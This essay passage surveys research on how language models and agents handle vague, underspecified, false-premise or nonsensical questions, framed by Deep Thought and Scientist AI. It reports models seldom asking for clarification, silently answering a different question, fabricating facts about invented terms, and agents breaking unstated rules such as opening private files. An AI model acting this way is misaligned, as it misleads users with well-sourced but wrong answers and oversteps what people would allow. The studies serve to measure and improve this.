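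An explanation might have helped the makers. Scientist AI is supposed to give reasons for its answers, and the 2026 version can list the intermediate statements that a probability depends on. If Deep Thought had shown its working, the makers might have found the question in it. Bengio and colleagues admit, though, that a machine could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and these would not appear in its explanations.

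The story also suggests that a machine that only talks can still cause a planet to be built. Deep Thought has no hands and gives no orders. It offers to design the Earth, and its makers have the planet built and go to live on it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the general point in a comment beneath it: "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." The arrangement in the story is the one Bostrom describes, in which the machine supplies a blueprint and others carry it out. It protects people only if they examine the blueprint and are willing to reject it, and nobody in the novel seems to consider refusing.

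Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step. Yet one of the uses they propose, helping researchers build smarter AI systems, is close to what Deep Thought does for its makers. The 2026 design would estimate, before anyone saw an answer, the harm that releasing it could cause. Deep Thought's makers had no such check. But to reject the Earth because of its eventual fate, the design would have had to predict a hyperspace bypass ten million years ahead, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to prevent harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data.

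## What tests of language models on defective questions have found

Unlike Deep Thought, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Grok, seldom ask for clarification when a question is defective. Researchers usually test this by taking a good question and deleting a fact, replacing a precise term with a vague one, or adding something false. They then see how the model responds.

### Research agents and vague requests

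A deep research agent is a language model that plans its own searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools.

To learn what people leave out, they first gathered two weeks of queries from three junior researchers. The researchers rewrote each query until the agent's report satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

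The team then had another model remove the same kinds of information from three existing sets of research questions, and checked the results by hand. One question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that preys on tiny worms. The vaguer version referred only to "a fungus". For that version, DR Tulu-8B's report discussed other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

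Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the missing information. These are the results for one set, ResearchQA, after the team had removed every kind of information it could from the queries. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the reports covered what the complete query called for.

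| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Score, complete query | Score, vague query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

On the other two sets, the agents stated assumptions more often, in up to 51% of runs, but none asked for clarification in more than 13%. Across all three sets, the vaguest queries cut scores by 26% to 65%. But the citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced answer to a different question without warning.

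In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may notice only the more serious omissions, in which case the assumptions themselves may do no harm.

Some drop in scores was inevitable, because each report was scored against the original query, which the agent never saw. Some omissions also made no difference to the score. DR Tulu-8B, for example, kept full marks on a question about treating moderate-to-severe eczema when the severity was removed. The drop in scores is therefore weaker evidence against the agents than how rarely they asked for clarification. The study excludes commercial research products whose searches outsiders cannot inspect.

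### What a reply would be worth

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, estimated how much clarifying questions could help agents that carry out computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting access to a folder. They wrote six defective versions of each of 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted the original tasks and every defective version through four different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

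The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with no stated goal. One request without a goal named a file but not what to produce from it. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule omitted from the request. It is harsh to mark agents against rules they were not given, but a user might still object if an agent had opened their private files.

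Nobody replied when the agents asked for clarification. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the same system's success rate on the task with full instructions. If *J* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure, and *F* is that success rate, the estimated gain is *F* − *J* when the agent asked and 0 when it did not.

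On this estimate, success on tasks with no stated goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. The rest of the gap comes from runs in which the agent never asked. Success on tasks with missing constraints would reach only 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked about rules. The harness affected the rate of asking more than the model did. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of defective runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

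The estimate assumes that the user can supply everything missing, so a reply always resolves the problem. This means setting *r* to one in the earlier calculation of when asking is worthwhile, whereas *r* was zero for Deep Thought's makers.

Even when models ask questions, they may ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions for each of three models, which had office tasks with missing details and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 was 43% of the way through its work when it first asked.

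Models sometimes answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, even when they can identify the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, could refer to any of three film versions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but at most about 5% of the time.

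Su and Cardie suspect that training models to give answers people rate as helpful discourages them from showing doubt. Their evidence that the models recognise ambiguity is weaker than it looks. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have caught all the ambiguous ones.

### Thinking longer about problems with no solution

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, open with Deep Thought announcing "Forty-two". They compare it with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to write out long chains of thought before answering. They asked it "What is the value of a?" and told it nothing else. After thousands of tokens, or fragments of words, it answered 2. (They also say that Deep Thought took hundreds of years, which is much too fast.)

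Fan and colleagues call a premise missing if a problem has exactly one valid answer with all its premises but none or several without that one. They built 990 problems with missing premises in three ways. Some were formulas with undefined variables. Others joined the story from one school problem to the question from another, such as a story about someone eating cookies followed by a question about how many pencils she had. The rest were ordinary problems with a necessary fact removed.

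On the 582 school problems with a number removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 1,226 on the complete versions. It abstained in only 16.5% of cases, either by pointing out the gap and declining to answer or by asking for the number. GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning training, wrote about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained in 46.9% of cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also wrote more when a number was missing, but it abstained in 55.7% of cases, the highest rate of any model on these problems.

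In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, on average at about the second step, but then went on guessing and rereading. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards correct answers without limiting how long a model takes to reach them. When they trained a small model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it also began to write longer responses and abstain less often.

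*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of reasoning training on a much broader set of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog whose dose is prescribed in milligrams per kilogram, but omits her weight. Others rest on false premises, ask for opinions, concern recent events or have no known answer. The models did well on some of the questions with no known answer but struggled with most other kinds, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

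Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the version from which its developers built it. More recently, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their counterparts and also found that the reasoning models abstain less well. They think at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

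Better training may fix much of this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that two models, after training on problems with missing premises, hesitated less on hard but solvable mathematics and solved slightly more of it. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by adding instructions that described when not to answer, though they doubted that this taught the models to reason about uncertainty.

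### Choosing the right question

A model that notices missing information still has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack one fact needed to solve them, and models pick the question to ask from a list. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many remain, the model should ask how many she had at the start.

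The best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but none passed 50% on logic puzzles or on planning how to stack blocks. A simple program that searched up to ten steps back from the goal scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the planning problems. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its score at choosing the question barely changed. Being able to solve a problem therefore did not guarantee that a model could identify what was missing from it.

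The tests ended in March 2025 and used models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do much better. The tests also listed the possible questions, so the models did not have to come up with their own. Musk and xAI hope for a machine that can suggest questions nobody has thought to ask, an ability QuestBench does not test.

### False premises

Some questions include all the necessary details but assume something untrue, so the useful reply is a correction. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. On average, the models detected 51.5% of the flaws. In a comparison of 400 flawed requests with matching sound ones, they wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones. They could therefore have objected much more often without much risk of annoying people.

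Models have similar trouble with questions from real users. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses questions people posted on Reddit, half of them with false assumptions, and finds that models answer both kinds equally fluently. Asking the models whether a question was sound helped only a little. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and a fifth scored 0.43 because it approved nearly everything.

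Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms for *PhantomBench* and asked 21 models about them. In some cases, the models made up information 86.7% of the time on average. Even leading models sometimes answered instead of abstaining, especially when the question was worded as if the thing existed.

Language models' internal activity suggests that they can detect an impossible question and still answer it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested models on mathematical and programming questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which has no value. Before a model began its reply, a pattern in its internal activity already distinguished impossible questions from answerable ones. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how often the model treated a question as invalid. But the pattern had almost nothing in common with the one that makes models refuse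 harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that refusal training does not draw on.

### Questions with no determinate content

The tests above use questions that lack a fact or contain a mistake. BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, instead uses 100 questions that make no sense at all. They combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in plausible but incoherent ways. In results published by Arena, a company that compares AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 48% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Several families of models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

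Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and the gap between companies makes this plausible. The exact ranking is less certain, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that marked the answers. Arena also doesn't mention including any sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

None of these tests quite reproduces the request in Adams's story, where Lunkwill and Fook sincerely wanted something but could not say what. Huang and colleagues' tasks without a goal look most like that request to the agent, but the researchers had a definite goal and marked the work against it. With "What is the value of a?", nobody has a value in mind, which is closer to Lunkwill and Fook's situation, but it is at least clear that the answer should be a value. Gostev's questions have no sensible answer, but he wrote them as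 traps.

Testing their case would require people who, like them, had no complete version of their question. Researchers could not mark replies against one, and would instead have to judge whether the conversation left people with a question they recognised as their own. The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study came closest to this position. They revised their queries after reading unsatisfactory reports, and some may have discovered what they wanted only by seeing what they did not want. The study used their revisions to decide what to delete from other queries, not to find out how an agent could have helped.

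### Questions that somebody had already stated

In mathematics, by contrast, people often state a question exactly long before anyone can answer it. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. Anyone who understands it knows that a proof covering every such number, or a single counterexample, would settle it.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI found it. Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. For Goldbach's conjecture, they can do this by reading one short line.
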